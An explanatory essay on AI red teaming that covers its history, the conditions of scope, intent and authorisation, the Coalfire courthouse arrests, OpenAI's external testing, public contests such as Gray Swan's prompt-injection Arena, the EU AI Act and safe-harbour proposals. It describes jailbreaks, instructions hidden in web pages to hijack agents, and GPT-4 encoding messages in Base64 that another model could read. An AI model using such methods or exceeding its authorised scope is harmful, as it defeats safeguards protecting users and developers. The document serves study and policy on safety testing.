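# Adversarial testing of AI systems as safety work: scope, intent and authorisation

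## What separates a test from an attack

Adversarial testing of an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave to learn how it can fail. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, get a customer-service assistant to reveal another customer's records, or look for a way into the computers on which a company stores its models. People who do this for safety use the same methods as people who do it for harm. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses, as relying on "the same methodologies and tools that attackers employ". A record of what somebody did is therefore rarely enough to show whether they were running a test. One also has to know what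 they were allowed to access, what they were trying to achieve, and who had agreed to it.

### From war games to chatbots

Most people in AI call this work "red teaming". The "red" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators imitate attackers against classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the practice spread through US government agencies, and security red teams began testing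 physical security and whether staff could be deceived, as well as networks.

In all these settings the red team answered to the side it was attacking, so nobody needed to ask whether it had permission. The officers who moved the red pieces were Prussians, and the analysts who played the Soviet side worked for the US government.

The AI field borrowed the term "red teaming" and uses it more loosely. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that AI red teaming may involve no hacking. Participants can simply type ordinary sentences into a chatbot until one works as a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some security professionals resent this looser use. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a cybersecurity practitioner described colleagues as "really salty"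 about people who apply the name to checks for fairness or transparency. The same researchers found that "attack" and "adversarial" had also become ambiguous, sometimes referring to malicious behaviour and sometimes only to testing a model under extreme or unexpected conditions.

The official definitions differ on permission as well as subject matter. NIST's security glossary, in an entry taken from a 2022 government source, describes a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", which excludes unauthorised groups, however skilled or well-meaning. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red teaming as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, and added that testers "often" work in a controlled setting and together with the system's developers. Since neither condition is required, the definition,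 read literally, covers a stranger who methodically probes a chatbot and tells nobody, even if the stranger is looking for flaws to use in fraud.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, criticised the order at the time for making red teaming an umbrella term for many kinds of test and for not discussing independent researchers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* describes a narrower order, issued in June 2026, on voluntary government testing before release. The 2023 wording no longer has legal force, but Majumdar and colleagues use nearly the same words as their working definition.

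A broad definition is useful because AI systems can harm ordinary users when no attacker is present, and a tester who looks only for break-ins will miss discriminatory or false answers. This is a reason to count more kinds of flaw, but not to drop the requirement that testers have permission.

### Scope, intent and authorisation

The scope of a test defines which systems it may target, which methods and data it may use, and when it may run. Testers need these limits because even an authorised person with good intentions can do damage. NIST warns in its testing guide that penetration testing can take a system out of service or expose sensitive data, and advises organisations to consider testing a separate copy with invented personal details instead of real ones. For an AI model, the scope also has to cover which kinds of harmful answer testers may seek and where they may store them.

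Intent is the purpose of the probing. The University at Albany (2019), in a glossary of the field, defines red teaming as simulating an adversary "for the purpose of informing or improving defensive capabilities". Without a condition like this, an employee with full permission who collects jailbreaks to sell them would count as a safety tester. Nobody can inspect a motive directly, so the evidence has to come from conduct, such as whether the tester stopped once the flaw was plain, whether they took more data than they needed to prove it, and whom they told.

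People in computer security have argued over these questions for decades. Singh and colleagues recount how "white hat" hackers worked openly with companies, while "black hats" kept to themselves and traded ways of exploiting flaws. A third group, the "grey hats", published flaws to force companies to fix them. Grey hats are harder to judge because publishing a flaw can help both the people fixing it and the people exploiting it.

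Authorisation is permission to test a system from someone with the power to give it. A tester with good intentions still needs it, because the system's owner bears the consequences if a test goes wrong, has duties to the people whose data the system holds, and may know of dangers the tester cannot see. Authorisation also settles who is responsible. NIST tells organisations to define the roles of those who approve tests and those who carry them out, and to hold named people accountable for following the policy.

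Professional testers put all this into a document called the rules of engagement. It lists what is in scope, what is forbidden, whom to call and when to stop. According to NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, the parties set these rules before the test begins, and the rules give the team "authority to conduct defined activities" without asking again at each step. For any other activity, a tester has only the permission that any member of the public has.

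### One prompt, four senders

Suppose a company sells a chatbot, and a jailbreak prompt makes it explain how to prepare a poison. Four people send the same prompt and get the same answer.

| Sender | Permission | Limits | Handling of the answer | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tester | Written approval from the manager responsible for the chatbot | Test account, agreed subjects, fixed dates | Stores it in a restricted log and alerts the team that repairs safeguards | The tester and the approving manager |
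| Contractor | A contract that covers a test copy only | Ignores them and sends the prompt to the live service | Reports the flaw to the company | The contractor for the overstep, the company for its supervision |
| Independent researcher | None; the terms of service forbid jailbreaks | Self-imposed: own account, nobody else's data | Reports it privately, then publishes without the recipe | The researcher alone, who may lose the account or face a legal claim |
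| Criminal | None | None | Uses it or sells it | Nobody, unless investigators find the sender |

An automated filter that reads only the prompt cannot tell a tester from an attacker, because the differences lie in documents the filter never receives and in what each person does next.

A contractor who tests a company's live service after agreeing to test only a copy has exceeded the authorisation, though the test may well do no harm and the report may be useful. The company may have chosen a copy because its live service logs every answer, or because a burst of strange prompts would send its security staff looking for an attacker. Exceeding the authorisation even once also makes the contractor's later assurances harder to believe. This is partly why NIST advises organisations to vet outside testers for integrity as well as skill, and to ask them to accept some of the risk.

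The researcher is harder to classify. This person is not a red team under NIST's definition, but the same work qualifies under the wording of the 2023 order. The law was also unclear when the order came out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that US law protects some good-faith security research, for example through an exemption from the copyright rules on bypassing digital locks, but that nobody could be sure the protection covered testing a chatbot's guardrails. Advocates of a safe harbour, a promise or law that shields good-faith testers who follow set rules, want to close that gap. Until that happens, neither the researcher nor the criminal has permission, and only their conduct distinguishes them.

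### Model, product and company systems

The contractor in the example had permission for one target and tested another. This mistake is easy to make because people use "the AI" to mean at least three things.

The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The product is the application built around it, with user accounts, filters, stored conversations and connections to other services. Behind both are the company's own computer systems, including staff laptops, payroll, source code and the servers that hold the model. Executive Order 14110 separated an "AI model" from an "AI system", and defined the latter to include any software, hardware or tool operating even partly on AI. Its definition of red teaming used the wider term, so it gave little help in deciding what a tester might touch.

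CSET's examples show how the targets differ. Getting a chatbot to produce hate speech is a test of the model and its safeguards. Extracting private data through a chatbot's third-party plug-in is a test of the product. Stealing the model requires breaking into the systems where the company stores it, which is ordinary computer intrusion.

The risks grow as testing moves from an isolated model to a live product and then to company systems. A prompt sent to an isolated copy of a model risks little beyond the answer itself, although that answer can be serious if the copy is a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. A test of a live product can reach customers' data, and a test of company systems can stop the business from working. Permission for one kind of test does not cover the next, and broader tests tend to need permission from more people. For example,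 a chatbot's developer cannot authorise testing of a plug-in that belongs to another firm.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect failures that come from its interaction with users, other software and the organisation around it. They want testing to cover the whole system, from the first decision to build it until its retirement. The criticism is fair, because a model that behaves well alone may still leak a customer's file once somebody connects it to the filing system. But testers who follow this advice will deal with systems that belong to more people, and will more often have to ask whether the person who invited them had the authority to do so.

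### The Coalfire arrests

The clearest example of that last problem comes from outside AI. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test the security of its computers and buildings. Coalfire had done similar work for it in 2015 without incident. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, carried a letter of authorisation signed by state court officials. The list of sites included the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

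The two men give their fullest account in a court filing from their later lawsuit, *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026). It is one side's version, though much of it rests on police video. On the morning of 10 September 2019, a court employee congratulated them on getting into the Judicial Branch's own building undetected. That night they entered the courthouse in Adel, set off the alarm and waited for the police. Officers read the letter, telephoned one of the officials who had signed it, and at 12:54 a.m. told the men they could leave. Two minutes later Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and told them the building belonged to the county, not the court. By 1:04 they were under arrest for burglary. They spent about 20 hours in jail, with bail set at $50,000 each.

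Other accounts are less favourable to the testers. The contract did not allow them to force doors or interfere with alarms, and according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020) the sheriff believed they had done both. They had used a plastic cutting board on the lock, but Coalfire firmly denied that they had touched the alarm. KrebsOnSecurity also relayed a report that one official on the contact list doubted the men had permission for physical break-ins, but in the filing, the official who took the call vouched for them.

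The two sides disagreed about the permitted hours. DeMercurio and Wynn cite a clause that allowed physical attacks between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) records that court officials told state senators that night-time tests needed separate approval, that they knew of no request for it, and that they had not expected anyone to enter after hours. Their account is hard to reconcile with the congratulations of 10 September, since the entry to the Judicial Branch's building had also taken place after hours. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the courts to investigate found the contract ambiguous and found no deception or ill intent on either side.

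The testers' intent was good and their scope was muddled, but the sheriff objected mainly to their authorisation. County offices with no connection to the courts shared the building, and his own department guarded it. According to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*, county officials maintained that the letter was invalid because the county owned the courthouse. The investigators thought the state courts could probably manage security in the areas they oversaw, but could not say whether that power went beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. The courts had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not known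 of the split in ownership. The letter came from real officials and gave the correct address, but it may not have given the two men any right to be in the hallway.

Iowa's chief justice responded in October 2019 by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers, and by ordering court administrators to consult local officials and have a lawyer review every contract. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, argue that these restrictions create blind spots, because only the banned kind of testing had exposed the weaknesses they found. They are probably right about the ban on night work. But the requirement to consult the county directly addresses what went wrong. A county official could have approved the test without warning the deputies on patrol, which would have kept the surprise the courts wanted.

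Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and then dropped them on 30 January 2020. The men sued the county and the sheriff for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to an Ars Technica report that appears in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. Their lawyer announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that the parties had settled on 21 January 2026. The defendants would pay $600,000, and the two men would drop the case. DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. The sum is large for a county that had called the men burglars, but the settlement was not a court ruling and did not decide whether state court officials could let anyone into a county building at night.

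## Testing by invitation: OpenAI's outside testers and public contests

OpenAI owns its models and runs the servers, so it may attack the models itself and authorise other people to do so, whereas the court officials in Iowa may not have had the authority to permit the testing there. OpenAI still has to explain why asking strangers to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot counts as safety work. The usual explanation is that criminals will look for the same flaws, and a developer that finds them first can repair them. This holds only if the developer makes the repairs, because a collection of jailbreaks that still work is useful only to attackers.

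*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outside testers, which OpenAI has done since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Outsiders find risks that the company had not thought of. People testing GPT-4o's spoken conversation, for example, heard the model unintentionally imitate the user's own voice. Outsiders also find ways past existing safeguards. Testers of the DALL-E systems found a class of indirect visual descriptions that got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Some testers, such as the scientists who judged how well the o1 models could design biology experiments, have knowledge that the company lacks. The fourth reason is independence, which is supposed to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

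The paper gives a concrete example for each of the first three reasons but none for independence. Critics attack that reason most, because OpenAI decides whom to invite.

### How OpenAI runs a test

Planning starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm with the system, to whom, and how. OpenAI's own staff first decide what to test, since they have seen the early results and know which abilities to expect. They then recruit outside testers to suit those choices. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3 they gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias. The outside testers can then narrow or widen the list of what to test.

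The company must also choose which version of the model to hand over, and each has drawbacks. Testers who get an early model without safeguards can learn what it is capable of, because it has not yet been trained to refuse. But it is awkward to use and may seem less capable than the finished model, and some of the flaws they find will be gone by release. Testers who get a nearly finished version can attack its refusals and filters, but probably not the monitoring and account bans that will be added later. Only the released product has all of these safeguards, and by then the public is using it too.

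OpenAI then gives testers instructions that describe the model and its safeguards, name the risks that matter most, and explain how to record results. It leaves testers free to explore when the aim is to discover new risks, but may fix the subjects and the imagined attacker in advance when the aim is to check a known one. The choice of interface also affects the testing, since programmatic access lets testers send prompts in bulk, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see.

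These instructions resemble the rules of engagement that security testers sign, but they deal mainly with what to look for. Ahmad and colleagues do not list forbidden actions or stopping conditions among their contents. Such limits matter little when the target is a chatbot that can only produce text, but much more when it is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software.

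Testers record the prompt, the answer, the type of harm, how serious they think it is, and why. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the answer broke an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. The best examples become automated tests. With DALL-E 3, testers exploring freely found gaps in the handling of misinformation, self-harm and sexual content. Staff used the testers' prompts as seeds from which GPT-4 generated many more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten each bad prompt. OpenAI can repeat a test like this on later models quickly and at little cost. Turning findings into automated tests is the best justification for the exercise, because every later version can then be checked for a flaw that one person found.

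In the GPT-4 exercise of 2023, testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. OpenAI then measured whether GPT-4 could disguise a message that another model could read. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company used early rounds to decide what to test next, and published some harmful answers but not the full set of attacks.

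In 2023, having experts type prompts by hand was a reasonable way to test a chatbot. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing its existing approaches to red teaming as a bottleneck that would not scale (*GPT-Red*, 2026). It also reported that its latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to be informative. The company had trained a model, GPT-Red, to carry out the attacks.

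### The limits OpenAI admits

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Models change after a test, so the findings go out of date. The work is too expensive for many smaller organisations. Testers have to think like abusers and read the model's output, which can harm them, especially if they belong to groups the material targets. The paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

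Testing also creates risks. Criminals could use a new jailbreak if it leaked, so the company has to control who sees the results. Testers often have research or businesses of their own, and early access to a model gives them an unfair advantage. This makes it harder to claim that they are independent, since people who know enough to test a model well often gain something from being invited.

A shortage of expertise seems likely to be the most serious limit on this testing. As models get better at specialised subjects, fewer people can tell whether an answer is dangerous, and a company cannot repair a flaw that none of its testers recognised. Automation can produce more attacks, but someone still has to judge the difficult answers.

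### Larger groups and who sets their scope

One way to reduce a company's control over testing is to admit testers it would not have picked. The 2023 exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, opened testing to conference-goers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "public red teaming model" in which a public body helps to run the test, and describes three pilots from 2024. Kahn (2026) covers a commercial version with cash prizes in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

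| Exercise | Testers | Target | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's external red teaming | Invited experts | OpenAI's models, before or after release | OpenAI, with suggestions from the testers |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Conference-goers | Models from several developers | The organisers, who wrote the challenges |
| US pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 adult residents of the United States | Three language models | A NIST programme, which defined the scenarios |
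| CAMLIS security conference, October 2024 | People drawn from the 30 top scorers in the US pilot | Office software from four owners who applied to take part | The organisers, using risk categories from a published list |
| Singapore challenge, late 2024 | Participants across nine countries | Language models | A Singapore government agency and its partners |
| Gray Swan's public Arena, October 2026 | People who sign up to compete | AI models with safeguards on | Gray Swan, with prize money from AI developers |

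In every row somebody other than the testers drew up the main questions. What changes is whether that somebody also built the model.

The DEF CON event was open to the most people but had some of the tightest limits. Participants had one round, a short time each, and access to the models only through an interface that the organisers provided. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under such conditions come to focus on the harms that are easiest to produce, and may not explore the harder ones. A large number of successful attacks at such an event is therefore poor evidence about risks that take a specialist a week to find.

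Kennedy and colleagues want the public to have more say over what testers look for. They argue that tests run inside a company miss things because the testers know too much about the system, have backgrounds that are too similar, or use the company's list of harms when users would draw up a different one. In the US pilot, participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, nonsense from a travel adviser and plot spoilers from a film guide. Spoilers are a sensible stand-in for information that a system ought to withhold, and nobody has to handle anything dangerous to test for them. The CAMLIS testers attacked the software and, unusually, also assessed whether the official risk categories were useful. The Singapore challenge looked for bias across languages and cultures, which a team in California would struggle to do alone.

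Proponents of this model have so far reported few results. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran the pilots, and one works for the Singapore agency. They report that the Singapore challenge produced data for new benchmarks, but they don't say how many flaws participants found or developers fixed.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, relaunched its Arena on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 contest funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or forum post and hoping that an agent would read and follow them during a task. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

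The Arena has clearer boundaries than the other public exercises. Contestants attack agents inside simulated environments. Gray Swan's staff and outside testers first try to escape from these environments, and the company monitors them for agents that break out. A human must operate each agent under test, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from current and future contests. Gray Swan offers models without safeguards only in private arenas, to vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. Before the relaunch, its rules required contestants to write every attack by hand and barred them from sharing jailbreaks until the company had awarded the prizes.

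Gray Swan earns money by testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it is not a disinterested judge, and its sponsors have an interest in the contest's results. Its contests have still produced unflattering results. In March 2026 Gray Swan reported that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models in an earlier contest, and that "no model came out clean". The paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on a large public competition in the same technique has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing institutes. Those two institutes had also judged a Gray Swan contest with a $170,000 prize pool (Gray Swan, 2025), so people outside the industry helped to decide which attacks counted.

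### Testing as a legal duty in Europe

OpenAI began this work by choice. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required adversarial testing from any company that provides a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". This is roughly a model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. Testing a model only to produce an impressive number for marketing would not meet this requirement.

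Article 55 does not define adversarial testing or specify who should do it, for how long, on which version of the model, or what result should stop a release. *Recital 114* says that testing should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, through "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not itself impose duties, and this one would in any case let a company use its own staff. Article 55 also gives outsiders no right to test. Its duty falls only on the model's provider, so it does not protect a researcher who probes a model uninvited.

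The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains much of the missing detail. CSET called its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. During the drafting, interface, a European think tank, described mandatory third-party assessment as arguably the most contentious measure and defended it against growing opposition from industry.

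The final text is a compromise closer to the think tank's position. Companies that sign the Code promise to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test their models. Independent means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The evaluators should get enough time and adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Evaluators should try at least as hard as the criminals who might misuse the model. The company may not store or analyse what the evaluators type without their express permission.

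The Code exempts a company from hiring outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second exception could become important if few evaluators are both skilled and independent. A testing firm that gets most of its income from one developer, for example, might not meet the Code's definition of independence.

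Providers do not have to sign the code. Article 55 lets them rely on an approved code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written to support a particular law. Only compliance with that standard creates a legal presumption that a provider has met its duties. Providers that follow neither a code nor the standard must persuade the Commission that another method is adequate.

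Nobody could enforce the duty for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the riskiest models. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can read what companies send, but it will not be able to repeat many of their tests.

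### What invited tests can prove

One successful attack proves that a model has a flaw, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is safe. Suppose each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is 3,000. After 3,000 failures and no successes, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about one in a thousand. If a service received a million such attacks, up to a thousand could still succeed.

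The real position is worse because attacks are not independent. Testers copy what worked last time, and real attackers may try something that no tester thought of. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of findings may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training agents on more prompt-injection attacks left them easier to hijack. The 272,000 attacks in Gray Swan's contest are good evidence that all 13 models had flaws, but if every attack had failed, they would have been much weaker evidence that the models were safe.

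Defenders of testing can reply that it measures how hard a model is to break, even if it cannot guarantee that nobody will break it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, testers broke some Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever testers usually broke them within about a day. These times are useful to a buyer or a regulator, but they depend on who is testing, and Fredrikson also said that fewer people are able and willing to attack the best models as the work has become more technical. If a model takes longer to break, its safeguards may have improved, or the strongest testers may have stopped taking part.

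Another complaint is that the company chooses both the testers and the questions. OpenAI answers that its staff know the model best and that the experts can add to the list of questions. This is a fair reason for staff to write the first draft, but it does not explain why the company should have the last word. Even testers who choose their own methods may not control how the results are judged and reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement, apparently Google DeepMind's, in which outside groups decided how to test, but the company's own experts rated how severe the results were and wrote the reports. The Code addresses this problem directly because its definition of independence covers the evaluators' conclusions as well as their finances. Some companies have gone further and taken in embedded evaluators, who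 are outside assessors with staff-like access.

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University make the broadest criticism. They examined the research literature and six exercises, including those on GPT-4, an early Claude and the DEF CON models. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, what it should cover or what should happen afterwards. The organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the exercises. They conclude that offering such a vague practice as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", a show of protection that reassures people without making them much safer.

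Feffer and colleagues' evidence predates the EU Code and comes from what companies chose to disclose, and they accept that firms may do better work in private. But they offer a practical remedy, a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test. OpenAI's paper, published later the same year, answers several of them, such as who is on the team, which model they get and what instructions they follow. It does not answer the most important ones, which are how much risk is acceptable and who must act if a test finds more than that. In it, Ahmad and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues when they concede that red teaming is no panacea, and agree that it needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Without a threshold, a company can run an honest test, find serious flaws and release the model anyway, and nobody can show that it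 broke a commitment.

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that testing products against clear safety specifications should take priority over testing them against abstract ethical principles. An assistant for novelists may need to write violent scenes that a maths tutor for children should refuse. With a specification for each product, testers know in advance what counts as a breach. Wang and colleagues also want tests to reflect what real attackers can do. Someone using a public chatbot cannot send unlimited suspicious prompts, because the company may notice and ban them, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The researchers would also test the monitoring and bans, since these help protect the public.

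Testing against a specification would remove much of the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues complain about and make failures harder to explain away. Its weakness is that the company usually writes the specification. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that a firm may profit from an engaging, even addictive product that harms some vulnerable users. If the specification doesn't mention addiction, a tester who follows it will pass the product. Open-ended testing is slower and harder to score, but it lets outsiders report harms that the company left out.

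## Testing without permission: the campaign to protect independent researchers

Unlike the people who tested models for OpenAI, at DEF CON and in Gray Swan's Arena, most researchers who study AI systems have no invitation and use ordinary customer accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the rules for those accounts discourage honest researchers from studying flaws that criminals exploit anyway. Longpre and 22 co-authors, most of them at American universities, had run such tests themselves. They asked AI developers for a safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Testing in good faith meant looking for flaws in order to report them and taking care to avoid harm.

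### Rules written for criminals

Customers of a chatbot accept a usage policy, which lists what they may not do with it, and terms of service, which make the policy legally binding. Usage policies generally forbid more than the law does. They ban attempts to obtain hate speech, misinformation or abusive images, and some explicitly ban jailbreaks or adversarial testing. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help somebody build a weapon has to ask it for that help, which breaks the rules. The company may then close the researcher's account and may have grounds to sue.

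Outsiders still did useful work. They found that safeguards had weaknesses in languages with little training data, that software could search for jailbreaks automatically, and that customers could use the companies' own customisation tools to remove a model's safeguards undetected.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. They describe one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, who had shown that Midjourney's system had a plagiarism problem. The company repeatedly closed his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open another account. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that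 if their knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Fear of losing an account also affects what researchers study. Some chose milder subjects than the ones they thought important, or shared their findings only with friends. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it and run it on their own computers, where no company could cut them off. If this pattern is common, outside research concentrates on the systems that researchers can test without risking their accounts, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

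The evidence for that pattern is thin. It comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, who wanted the protection they were proposing. The co-authors also withheld most details of the suspensions to keep the researchers anonymous. But their sample left out anyone the rules had deterred from testing, so it could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. Their examples of legal threats come mostly from ordinary computer security, and suspension was the more immediate risk for someone testing a chatbot.

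### Seven developers compared

In early 2024 the team reviewed the published policies of seven developers. It checked what access each gave to its main model, whether it had a researcher programme, a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or a safe harbour, and whether it explained its penalties and heard appeals. The table gives the findings most relevant to anyone testing without an invitation.

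| Developer | Protection for outside testers | Reasons or appeals after a penalty | Researcher suspensions known to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, later extended to some safety research | Appeals | Yes |
| Google | A bug bounty for security flaws | Reasons | None reported |
| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as judge of good faith | Neither | Yes |
| Inflection | None | Reasons and appeals | Yes |
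| Meta | Security research, with Meta as judge of good faith | Neither | None reported |
| Midjourney | None | Appeals | Yes, the most |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, without an explicit legal promise | Neither | None reported |

The existing safe harbours covered research into traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account, but not getting a chatbot to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise gives little reassurance to a researcher whose findings will embarrass the company, because the company can withdraw it after reading the findings.

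OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the paper. The quick response suggests that the change was not very difficult to make. But the scope remained ambiguous, and the word "academic" may well exclude people like Southen. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if the tester disclosed the flaws properly, according to the team's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University.

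Several developers had programmes that gave selected researchers access, sometimes with free credits. Longpre and colleagues thought these useful but too small. Applicants might never hear back, and there was a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Eleven months later, several of the same researchers published a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which restated that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. The brief draws on the 2024 comparison, so it is weak evidence about what had changed since. It still makes the companies' position look awkward, because many prominent developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

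### What each side would promise

The proposal has two parts, either of which a company could adopt alone. Under the *legal* safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy (its published rules for reporting flaws). It would treat the research as authorised under anti-hacking law, make no copyright claim for bypassing its technical protections, and waive the terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been in good faith.

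A researcher with all of those promises could still lose their account. Under the *technical* safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had closed by mistake. It would also offer a transparent appeal, run an access programme with independent and timely review, and not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

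In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has placed in scope;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law;
- avoid invading privacy, disrupting services, destroying data or spoiling the product for other users;
- leave other people's data alone and, if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

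These duties closely resemble the rules of engagement that a hired tester signs, except that the company publishes them to everyone, so a stranger can accept them without asking. In effect, the safe harbour bases authorisation on how researchers behave rather than who they are. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition was that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

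### What US law says

A company's promise matters most where the law is unclear, and two federal laws leave doubt about adversarial testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main anti-hacking law, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it and companies can sue. Anyone with a chatbot account has permission to send prompts, but sending a jailbreak may exceed that permission.

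The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed authorised access when they reach parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they misuse access they already have. That reading helps a researcher who only types prompts more than one who gets a chatbot to open another customer's files. Longpre and colleagues warn that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated.

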